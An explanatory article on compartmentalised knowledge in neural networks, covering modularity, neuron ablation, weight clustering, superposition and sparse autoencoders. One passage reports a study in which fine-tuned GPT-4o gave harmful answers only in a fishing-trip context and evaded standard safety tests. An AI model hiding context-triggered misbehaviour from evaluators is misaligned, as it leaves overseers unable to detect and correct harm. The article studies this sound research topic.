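# Inspecting and predicting how an AI's learned knowledge is compartmentalised during training

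## Three meanings of compartmentalised knowledge

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts by trial and correction on examples. Nobody assigns a place in the network to each thing it learns. Grammar, arithmetic, the history of cities and how to be a polite assistant all go into the same set of numbers. After training, the network may keep them apart, mix them, or hold several unconnected copies of the same piece of knowledge. Knowledge is compartmentalised when a network stores or uses what it learned in one setting separately from related knowledge it learned in another. Researchers use "compartmentalisation" and the related term "modularity" for at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

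### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, to make the actual next token more likely. The training loss measures the model's error in nats. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over the text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 0.69 nats. If the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6 nats.

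Most current language models are transformers, whose anatomy Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a long survey of the field. Each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, and each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and brings in a mixture of what it finds there. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position by itself. Its individual units are the neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Both kinds of component add their output to a running total, the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ the stream is

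$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention heads have added their part.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training stops. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Public model families such as Pythia come with many checkpoints and their training text, so outsiders can examine a model partway through training.

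Engineers design a network as neurons, attention heads and layers, but the knowledge it learns may not be divided the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of thing. Researchers therefore also work with features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed set of proportions across many neurons, that represents one recognisable property of the input. Networks may hold more features than they have neurons by letting these directions overlap, which is called superposition.

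### Present in the model, used by the model

Suppose a researcher collects a model's activations for a few thousand city names and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether each city is a port. If the probe succeeds on cities that were not in its training data, the information can be read from the activations. This does not show that the model uses the information, since later layers may not depend on it, or the probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with being a port. A powerful probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, so a careful researcher trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

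To show use, one has to intervene. Ablation replaces the activity of chosen components with a neutral or altered value and measures what the model can no longer do. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the importance of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $M$ is a score such as its preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement, which can be zero, an average, or the same components' activity on a different prompt. A large drop in the score is good evidence that the components matter, but no drop is much weaker evidence that they don't, because another part of the network may carry the same information and compensate. For example, if a model has three copies of a fact, knocking out one may not change the score.

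A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Pharos Island" early on, and each word is one token. An attention head in an early layer, the previous-token head, records at every position which token came before it, so the position of "Island" is marked "preceded by Pharos". When "Pharos" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds the marked position and copies its token, and the model predicts "Island". In small models that consist only of attention heads, ablating the induction heads damages the ability to learn from earlier text. Circuits this clear are rare. A circuit counts as necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and as sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is replaced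 with altered values. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance.

### One city, three senses

Imagine a model that learns about Alexandria from English articles, Arabic articles and quiz questions.

The model must do several jobs with this material, such as making an Arabic verb agree with its subject and working out how old the city was in 1900. It has **separate parts** if such jobs depend on largely different neurons, so that disabling the neurons used for date arithmetic impairs the arithmetic but not the grammar. This is called functional modularity. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in six models of 24 to 123 billion weights. For each of 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning, they estimated which neurons contribute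 most, then replaced the activity of the top 0.1% and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so parts can be separate in this sense without being far apart in the network.

**Separate copies** are multiple representations of a single piece of knowledge. Suppose the training data says in both English and Arabic that Alexander the Great founded the city. The model could store the fact once and use it in either language, or it could learn the fact separately in each, in which case the English articles would not improve its Arabic answers. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) uses "compartmentalization" in this sense: a model treats several presentations of one underlying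 structure as partly or wholly distinct, and in the worst case it builds a complete representation for each. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data presents the structure in Arabic and the rest doesn't help, the model could need $1/\varepsilon$ times as much data to learn it in Arabic, or a hundred times as much if one article in a hundred is in Arabic. The copies also compete for the network's limited capacity.

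Knowledge can be divided along lines other than language. Howe and Wingate cite work by Calderon and colleagues in which leading models could recite facts in the style of a Wikipedia article but not produce them in answer to a question. This hints at separate copies, but a single copy that the question failed to retrieve would look the same. The duplication is avoidable, though. When Howe and Wingate gave the vocabulary of every presentation identical starting values, the model learned as efficiently as one trained on a single presentation. Training from ordinary random starting values did not find that solution.

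**Context-bound behaviour** means that a model's outputs depend on the context. If the quiz questions came from a website that wrongly credits Cleopatra with founding Alexandria, the trained model might name Alexander in ordinary conversation but Cleopatra whenever the prompt looks like a quiz. Someone who tests it only in conversation would then miss the error. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a more harmful example by further training OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers, meaning answers with harmful aims or advice, to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip.

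Each of the three can occur without the others. A model might use different neurons for date arithmetic and Arabic grammar but still store a single record of the founder, which it uses in both languages and in every format. Han and colleagues' result is equally compatible with a single record and with separate ones, because comparing skills gives little evidence about where a model stores a fact it encountered in two languages.

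A model can hold duplicate copies of knowledge without using separate neurons or behaving oddly. The English and Arabic records could be stored as different directions across the same neurons, and if both are correct, no quiz will reveal the duplication. Howe and Wingate's models illustrate the point about behaviour. Howe and Wingate encoded web text in equal shares across several artificial vocabularies that had no tokens in common. Learning was slower and the final loss higher, equally for every vocabulary, and this was detectable only by comparison with a model that had a single vocabulary.

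Context-bound behaviour could arise in a model that holds everything about the city in one shared store, if a single feature that marks the quiz format changes the model's final choice of answer. In the fish-recipe experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's public interface, which gives no access to weights or activations, so they established the behaviour but not how the knowledge behind it is organised.

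### Mixed neurons, separate directions

"Modular" and "distributed" sound like opposites, but a network can be both. Take a network with two neurons that must keep track of two quantities, $a$ for the age of the city and $b$ for whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. It sets

$$n_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both neurons respond to both quantities, so anyone who records them one at a time will call them mixed. The rest of the network recovers $a$ by computing $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$. If we ablate $n_1$ by setting it to zero, that calculation gives $(a-b)/2$, which contains only half of $a$ and also depends on $b$. The calculation of $b$ is corrupted in the same way. If we instead subtract from the pair $(n_1, n_2)$ its component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, we remove $a$ and leave $b$ unchanged. Removing the component along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ does the reverse.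 The two functions are therefore perfectly separable, along axes at 45 degrees to the neurons, even though each neuron carries both.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such hidden axes in trained networks. They used a test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage at one place impairs function A but spares B, and damage at another place does the reverse. They trained small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) on 11 cognitive tasks and picked two with no computation in common. In networks whose neurons had a tanh response curve, the index of double dissociation was 0.00 when they ablated groups of neurons. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed a rotation of the axes first, and to 0.47 with a more general linear transformation. With a different response curve, softplus,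 ablating groups of neurons already gave 0.59. So a fairly small design choice determined whether the separation was visible without changing the axes.

Their evidence for language models is weaker. They found one set of directions for grammar and another for meaning, and tested the split by retrieval, checking whether the sentences nearest to a given sentence along each set of directions shared its grammar or its meaning. Like a probe, this test shows that the information can be read out, but not whether the model uses the two sets separately. A flexible transformation also has more chances to find a separation than a strict one, which is a reason to limit it and to score it on fresh data, as Saha and colleagues did. Some distributed representations have no directions that separate in this way. A claim that a network is or isn't modular is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it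 is about neurons or directions.

### Inspection and prediction

Research on compartmentalisation has two aims that call for different evidence. Inspection asks how a given checkpoint is organised: which components or directions each ability depends on, whether the model holds a fact once or several times, and in which contexts a behaviour appears. An inspection succeeds when the researcher can name the parts, state beforehand what an intervention on them will do, and see that effect on inputs not used in the search. The effect has to be selective, because an ablation that damages every ability doesn't show where any one of them is located. The most informative test for separate copies is to teach the model a new fact in English, for example about Alexandria, and see whether its Arabic answers change. Varying the context while keeping the question fixed is enough to detect context-bound behaviour,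 provided that the tester has thought of the right context.

Even a good answer applies only to the checkpoint examined. Barez and colleagues note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change with further training while the ability stays the same.

Prediction uses the training data, the architecture or an early checkpoint to say how the model's knowledge will be organised later. For example, one could predict whether the finished model will hold one, two or three records of the founder if Arabic makes up one hundredth of the text and the quiz questions come last. A prediction succeeds if it is made before the observation, is specific enough to be proved wrong, and does better than a simple guess, such as that the late checkpoint will be organised like the early one.

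Most published work does not meet the first of these requirements. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes foreshadow changes in behaviour are retrospective. Researchers analyse the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints, so they know what to look for, which a forecaster does not. Biderman and colleagues provide an exception on a narrow problem. They use smaller models and partly trained ones to forecast whether a model will memorise a particular passage. They judge a forecast mainly by how few cases it misses, because a missed case means a full training run that produces a model which leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute.

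### What depends on the answers

A developer may want to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, such as knowledge about pathogens. If that knowledge depends on its own neurons or directions, ablating them does little harm to the model's other abilities. But if the model holds separate copies for different languages, deleting the English copy can leave the Arabic one in place, and a test in English won't detect it.

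Safety tests have the same weakness on a larger scale, because every test takes place in some context. The GPT-4o model with the poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model on a truthfulness benchmark. Developers try to remedy misbehaviour by mixing harmless examples with the harmful ones, or by training the model further on harmless examples alone. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden behaviour of this sort after each of these remedies, which reduced the misbehaviour but also made it harder to find.

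Abilities can arrive abruptly. In models that Olsson and colleagues followed, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the overall loss showed only a small bump. A test of behaviour shortly before that window would have given no warning, but an earlier internal sign would let a developer change the data or stop the run. Barez and colleagues describe two cases in which internal changes came first. In one, attention heads took on syntactic patterns before the model improved on a grammar test. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before recall improved.

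## Do different tasks use different parts of the network?

The direct way to find the neurons a task depends on is to replace each neuron's activity in turn and measure how much the answer changes. The smallest of the six models that Han and colleagues studied has 1.3 million neurons in its MLP layers, so a single prompt would take 1.3 million runs. They instead used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all those replacements at once, and then counted how many of the highest-scoring neurons different tasks share. Other researchers have looked for groups in the connections between neurons, without considering tasks. Their networks look much less modular, largely because they measured how neurons are connected rather than how many neurons tasks share.

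### Scoring every neuron at once

Attribution patching starts from two prompts that differ as little as possible but need different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer.
2. For each neuron, subtract its activation on the alternative prompt from its activation on the original one.
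3. Compute the gradient of the answer difference. The answer difference is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", and the gradient is the rate at which that difference changes as a neuron's activation rises. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all neurons.
4. Multiply the two numbers, add up the products over all the prompt pairs in the task, and rank the neurons.

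For neuron $i$, the score on one pair is

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the answer difference. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the plural prompt and 0.5 on the singular one, and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron might distinguish the prompts more sharply but have a gradient of zero, because nothing later in the network uses its signal to choose the verb. It scores zero, although a probe could still read the number of the subject from it.

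The score is only an estimate, because it assumes that the effect of a replacement grows linearly. Where the network's response has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even if a full replacement would change the answer. Han and colleagues cite the method's good results on a benchmark for such techniques, and they also checked their top neurons by ablating them.

The ranking picks out neurons that carry the difference between the two prompts in a pair, not everything the task requires. For example, a neuron that responds only to the problem being an addition has the same activation for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so it scores zero no matter how much the model relies on it. The comparison is also likely to miss parts of the network that serve every task in the same way.

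### How much two tasks share

To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model, and computed the Jaccard overlap. This is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two lists of 100 neurons share 23, they contain 100 + 100 − 23 = 177 different neurons, so their Jaccard overlap is 23/177, or 13%. Jaccard figures look low to readers who take them as the share of one list that also appears on the other, which here is 23%.

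The 46 tasks fall into four domains, one for each of four networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, such as the agreement of subject and verb. Twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic, and predicting the output of short pieces of code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. A task counted for a model only if the model answered both versions correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

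The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. If the lists are equally long, two tasks share on average about 23 of every 100 top neurons within a domain and about 6 of every 100 across domains. "The formal reasoning neurons" is therefore a loose name for many partly overlapping sets. The overlap across domains is still about sixty times the 0.05% expected for two random lists of this length.

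Han and colleagues also ran ablations to test whether one task suffers when another task's neurons fail, which overlap among highly ranked neurons doesn't show. They set each ablated neuron to the value it has on the alternative version of the problem being solved. For example, the model might work out 132 − 129 while neurons chosen on a multiplication task take the values they have for 130 − 129. If the model gets the subtraction wrong, the two tasks rely on some of the same neurons. The drops below are in percentage points of accuracy.

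| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on the domain's other tasks | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall drops of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them are averages over pairs of tasks. About two thirds of the within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and the largest effect, so the within-domain drop is only about 19 points if each domain counts equally. Language separates most cleanly from the other domains. For social reasoning, ablation also does more damage within the domain than across domains, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.074 for damage done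 by ablating social neurons and 0.146 for damage done to social tasks).

The size of these drops also depends on the kind of ablation. Giving the neurons their values from the alternative problem pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activity. The within-domain drop then shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 points for physical reasoning. The drops within domains were still two to twenty times as large as those across domains, so the neurons were still selective. They strongly influence which answer the model gives, but when they carry no information, other parts of the network make up for most of the loss.

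Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B to explain in free text why a rubber band left in a hot car behaves differently from a fresh one. They set the top 5% of neurons for one domain at a time to zero. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors, and without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation, although the evidence comes from one question and one model.

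### Thresholds, a weak model and similar wording

The choice of 0.1% matters a good deal. Averaged over the six models, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap falls steadily as the list gets longer:

| Share of neurons on the list | Within domains | Across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

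The difference is statistically significant in every row, and Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation is strongest among the most important neurons. They add that longer lists overlap more by chance, but two random lists of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the 10.2% is real sharing. Specialisation also weakens with longer lists in the ablation results. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% lowers performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 in other domains, a ratio of 2.6, compared with about 9 for the top 0.1%. Someone who saw only the last row of the table would probably describe these models as mostly shared, with some specialisation.

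To check whether the method would produce such a pattern in any model, Han and colleagues ran it on GPT-2, an early model with 124 million weights that can do the language tasks but fails the others. The pattern was much weaker, and it nearly vanished when the language tasks were left out (a ratio of 1.57, p = 0.05). They infer that modular organisation depends on being able to solve the tasks. This is reasonable, but GPT-2 tended to favour the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which left the method little to attribute. The weak pattern could therefore be due to a lack of signal as easily as a lack of modules. An untrained copy of each large model would be a closer comparison, since tasks can share neurons to some extent even in untrained networks.

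Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, so they might share neurons only because of their vocabulary. To test this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, and scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Of four measures of similar wording or meaning, the best used a model that represents whole sentences and scored 0.39, while Qwen's own input representations scored 0.04. In a regression, belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after they controlled for each measure. But the coefficient was only 0.14 when they controlled for the sentence model's measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the three cruder measures, so similarity of meaning probably explains part of the grouping.

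### Groups in the wiring

A different line of work starts from the weights and asks whether the network falls into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, treats a network as a graph in which every neuron is a node and the thickness of each connection is the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the neurons into $k$ groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and tries to make the normalised cut small:

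$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the connections that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total connection weight of each neuron, summed over the group. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses a boundary. The lower this share is, the more clusterable the network is.

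A low share could arise just because a few weights are large and most are small, so Filan also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, with 90% of the weights removed, the n-cut for four groups was 2.00, against 2.04 for the shuffled versions. Seven out of ten networks were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles. With dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, the n-cut was 1.84 against 2.04, and all ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles. The networks are clustered, but only slightly, since between 46% and 50% of the connection weight still crosses a boundary between groups, compared with 51% for a random arrangement. Large image classifiers trained by other researchers also tended to be more clusterable than their shuffles.

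Filan expected these groups to arise because different regions of a network process different kinds of input. Networks trained on a mixture of handwritten digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either alone, whereas this hypothesis predicts that the mixture would produce the cleanest division. Clusterability depended on learning, since it did not appear when networks could not learn their training data. But it also appeared in networks that had memorised random labels for random images, a task with no meaningful subtasks to separate.

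The groups have some connection to what the network does. When Filan and his collaborators removed them one at a time, more of them were important than would be expected from random groups of the same size. The neurons in a group were also easier to activate together. But the groups did not specialise in particular classes of image.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler measure and extended the question to language models. Their clusterability $C$ is the share of squared weight in a layer that stays inside clusters:

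$$C = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

With $k$ equal clusters and no structure, $C$ is about $1/k$. Golechha and colleagues found a $C$ of 0.6 for a small image classifier with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Pythia-70m, the smallest of their language models, also had a $C$ of 0.60 with two clusters, but 0.24 with four, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. They call such clusters "highly enmeshed".

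They then trained networks to have separate clusters by adding a reward for clusterability, $C$, to the usual loss. The new loss was $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} - \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, Pythia-70m had a $C$ of 0.97 with four clusters. A one-layer transformer learned addition with remainders perfectly while all its weight matrices became fully clusterable. Its internal number representations suggest that it used the same algorithm as an ordinary network, despite its very different wiring.

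The separate clusters did not specialise more than clusters in an ordinary network. In the image classifier, a single cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. When Golechha and colleagues trained a Gemma model with a billion weights on chemistry questions, hardly any cluster specialised in a category of question, with or without the reward, and the clustered model performed worse. Their GPT-2 results are hard to use because the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same measurements.

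Golechha and colleagues found one benefit of clustering, which was that the network needed fewer parameters to recognise a given class of image. They deleted connections until only those needed for that class remained, and the resulting circuits had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. By their count, the connections that the reward discourages make up only 0.37% of the network, so deleting those alone can't explain the difference. They tried this only on small image classifiers because the search takes a lot of computation.

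The lack of extra specialisation is less surprising given how Golechha and colleagues chose the clusters. They cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, regardless of what the neurons did. The reward makes the blocks independent but doesn't favour putting all of one task into one block. The researchers suspect that they looked at the wrong level of detail.

### Masks on individual weights

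An older approach lies between these two, examining the wiring for a particular task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, train a network and freeze its weights. For each weight $w_i$ they learn a switch $b_i$, which is 0 or 1, so that the network runs with $w_i' = w_i b_i$. They train the switches on one subtask, with a penalty that turns a weight off unless the subtask needs it. The weights left on are the module for that subtask. The switches have to be 0 or 1 because values in between could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes.

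Inverting the mask then tests whether the weights it keeps are used only for that task. Suppose a network has learned addition and multiplication, and the mask for addition leaves a third of the weights on. The inverted mask removes that third. If the network can still multiply but can no longer add, only addition needs the removed weights. If multiplication fails too, the two operations share weights. Han and colleagues use the same logic in their ablations, and they cite the mask study as part of the earlier evidence that modules can form without being built in.

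Learning a mask is a form of training, so it may create the subnetwork it appears to find. Golechha and colleagues describe an experiment by Wortsman and colleagues, who started from a network with random weights and found a subnetwork that performed well on each of several tasks, though nobody would say that the random network already had a module for each task. As with a powerful probe, researchers can control for this by running the search on an untrained network too and seeing how well it does there.

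### Shared wiring, separate use

Findings of domain-specific neurons and findings of tangled wiring can both be correct, because the prompt determines which connections affect the answer. In a transformer, every MLP neuron reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. One neuron might matter for verb agreement and another for judging whether an object floats. Each connects to thousands of coordinates of the stream, and many of their strongest connections are to the same ones, so no division of the weights will separate the two neurons cleanly. But if the first affects the answer only in grammar questions, and the second only in questions about floating, attribution patching will identify them as important for different tasks.

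The two approaches also consider different numbers of neurons. Clustering assigns every neuron to a group and uses all of their weights, whereas Han and colleagues' main result concerns one neuron in a thousand. As they include more neurons, their models look more like the enmeshed networks of Golechha and colleagues. A large network that is mostly shared could still contain a small set of influential, specialised neurons.

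Golechha and colleagues also produced the reverse case, in which the wiring was nearly separate but the parts were no more specialised. Evidence about tasks is therefore more useful than evidence about wiring for removing an ability from a model, because a clean division of the weights doesn't show which part holds the ability. The wiring matters more for studying one part of a network without having to keep track of the rest.

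Scale might also explain some of the difference. The weight studies used image classifiers and language models of up to about a billion weights, while Han and colleagues mainly used far larger models. They did not measure how clusterable those models are, so it is unknown whether large models with specialised neurons also have weights that divide more cleanly into clusters.

### Is modularity a general principle of intelligence?

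Han and colleagues conclude that if brains and language models arrive at the same division of labour by very different routes, intelligent systems may tend to need that division. Biologists reason similarly about wings, which they consider a good solution to the problem of flight partly because bats and birds evolved them separately. One traditional explanation for modules in the brain is that active neurons use a lot of energy, so the brain saves energy by activating only a few for each task. Training a language model involves no such pressure to save energy, so modules can evidently arise without it.

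Their alternative explanation is interference. Near the end of a detective novel, predicting the next word may require logic, a grasp of people's motives and some physics at once. If the same neurons carried all of this, the signals could corrupt each other. Learning would suffer too, because an adjustment that improved the network's handling of physics would disturb the rest. Separate neurons avoid both problems. The argument is plausible, but Han and colleagues did not test it. Testing it would require varying how often the domains occur together in the training text and checking whether the neurons separate more when the domains occur together more often.

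Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience and then wrote or selected tasks to fit them, so the choice of tasks is open to objection. They acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks in a brain scanner, and that their assignments to domains are hypotheses. Clustering the tasks by neuron overlap, without using the labels, recovered nearly the same groups. This is some evidence that the domains aren't arbitrary, although the clustering was set to produce exactly four groups. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a prompt format, with two solved examples before the question, and could share neurons for that reason alone.

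The cut-off of 0.1% is open to a similar objection. Han and colleagues respond with results at other thresholds, which show that the effect doesn't depend on one cut-off, but not how much of the whole network is modular. A general principle about how intelligent systems must be organised would presumably apply to more than the most influential 0.1% of their neurons, and the sharing at 5% suggests a weaker claim.

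The most serious difficulty, which Han and colleagues do not address, is that the models may have picked up the division from their training text, whereas bats and birds evolved flight independently. People write arithmetic, program code, stories about feelings and descriptions of physical objects in different kinds of text, with different vocabularies, perhaps in part because their own brains divide the work in this way. The close agreement among the six models is also weaker support than six independent cases would be, because all six are transformers and their training texts probably overlap heavily. None of them is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the designers build in separate subnetworks, so the specialisation did come from training. But it is hard to tell from models trained on ordinary human text whether the specialisation came from the demands of the tasks or from the way humans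 sort their writing.

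## Knowledge spread across many neurons

Han and colleagues compared tasks by counting the neurons they share. But neurons are often a poor unit to count, because with superposition each neuron takes part in several features. Researchers have therefore looked for better units, using sparse autoencoders on the activations and parameter decomposition on the weights. Neither method can yet reliably count the compartments in a large model, but both have found structure that searching neuron by neuron misses.

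### Three features in two neurons

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, include a case small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose two neurons have to record three features: whether a text is about chess, volcanoes or tax law. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the network uses three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

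$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The network stores a text by adding up the directions of its topics. It reads a topic back by taking the inner product of the activations with that topic's direction and replacing a negative result with zero. A text about chess alone has activations (1, 0), and the three inner products are 1, −½ and −½. The two unwanted values are interference, which arises because the directions are not perpendicular. Here both are negative, so the network replaces them with zero and all three readings are correct.

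A text about both chess and volcanoes has inner products of ½, ½ and −1 with the three topic directions, so the network reads both topics at half strength. If all three topics are present equally, their directions sum to (0, 0), and no method of reading could distinguish that text from one about none of them.

This matters more the more often the topics coincide. If each topic occurs independently in one text in a hundred, two or more occur together, and the overlapping arrangement fails, in only about 3 texts in 10,000. A network that gave chess and volcanoes a neuron each and ignored tax law would be wrong on about 1 text in 100. If each topic occurred in half of all texts, the overlapping arrangement would fail on half of them. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare.

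Some overlap is unavoidable. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps satisfy

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m},$$

which is 1.5 for three directions in a plane. The 120-degree arrangement has exactly that much.

Shi and colleagues describe an even smaller case, in which one neuron stores two features as +1 and −1. As the features become rarer, a readout that discards negative values recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear probe never explains more than half of either feature's variance. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

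### What a search by neurons gets wrong

Suppose a researcher ablates each of the two neurons in the first example separately by setting it to zero. Without the first neuron, the network can't detect chess but still detects volcanoes and tax law at three quarters of their strength. Without the second, it detects chess perfectly but can't distinguish volcanoes from tax law. The researcher would probably conclude that chess has its own compartment and that the other two topics share one.

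But the three directions are equally far apart, and chess looks special only because its direction lies along a neuron's axis. If we rotate all three directions, and the way the network reads them, by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to all three topics. The same search then finds only shared neurons, although the network stores and reads the same information as before. A search by neurons can therefore find a boundary that isn't there, or miss a real one, as in the earlier example of a city's age and a subject's number. Rotating the axes first, as Saha and colleagues did, helps to find boundaries the search would otherwise miss, but two rotated axes still give only two directions and can't pick out three overlapping features.

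Trained language models show signs of both errors. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which individual neurons detected French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In the larger model, a neuron that looks like the French compartment evidently holds little that the model needs. They also cite work on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where about 100 features from sparse autoencoders account for most of the behaviour, but about 1,500 neurons are needed to account for half. The ability therefore looks far more spread out when judged by neurons than by features.

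None of this overturns the results of Han and colleagues' ablations, but their overlap percentages are less reliable because they depend partly on how features happen to align with neurons. Counting features instead of neurons could raise or lower the percentages.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers collect activations $h$ at one place in the model, over many texts, and train the autoencoder to compute

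$$z=\sigma(Uh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It turns the activations into a much longer list $z$, whose entries researchers call latents, to leave open whether each is a real feature of the model. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each active latent by its own direction, a column of $D$, and adds them up to give the reconstruction $\hat h$. In the original design, training minimises

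$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The activity penalty also makes the latents too small, so later designs control sparsity in other ways. For example, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

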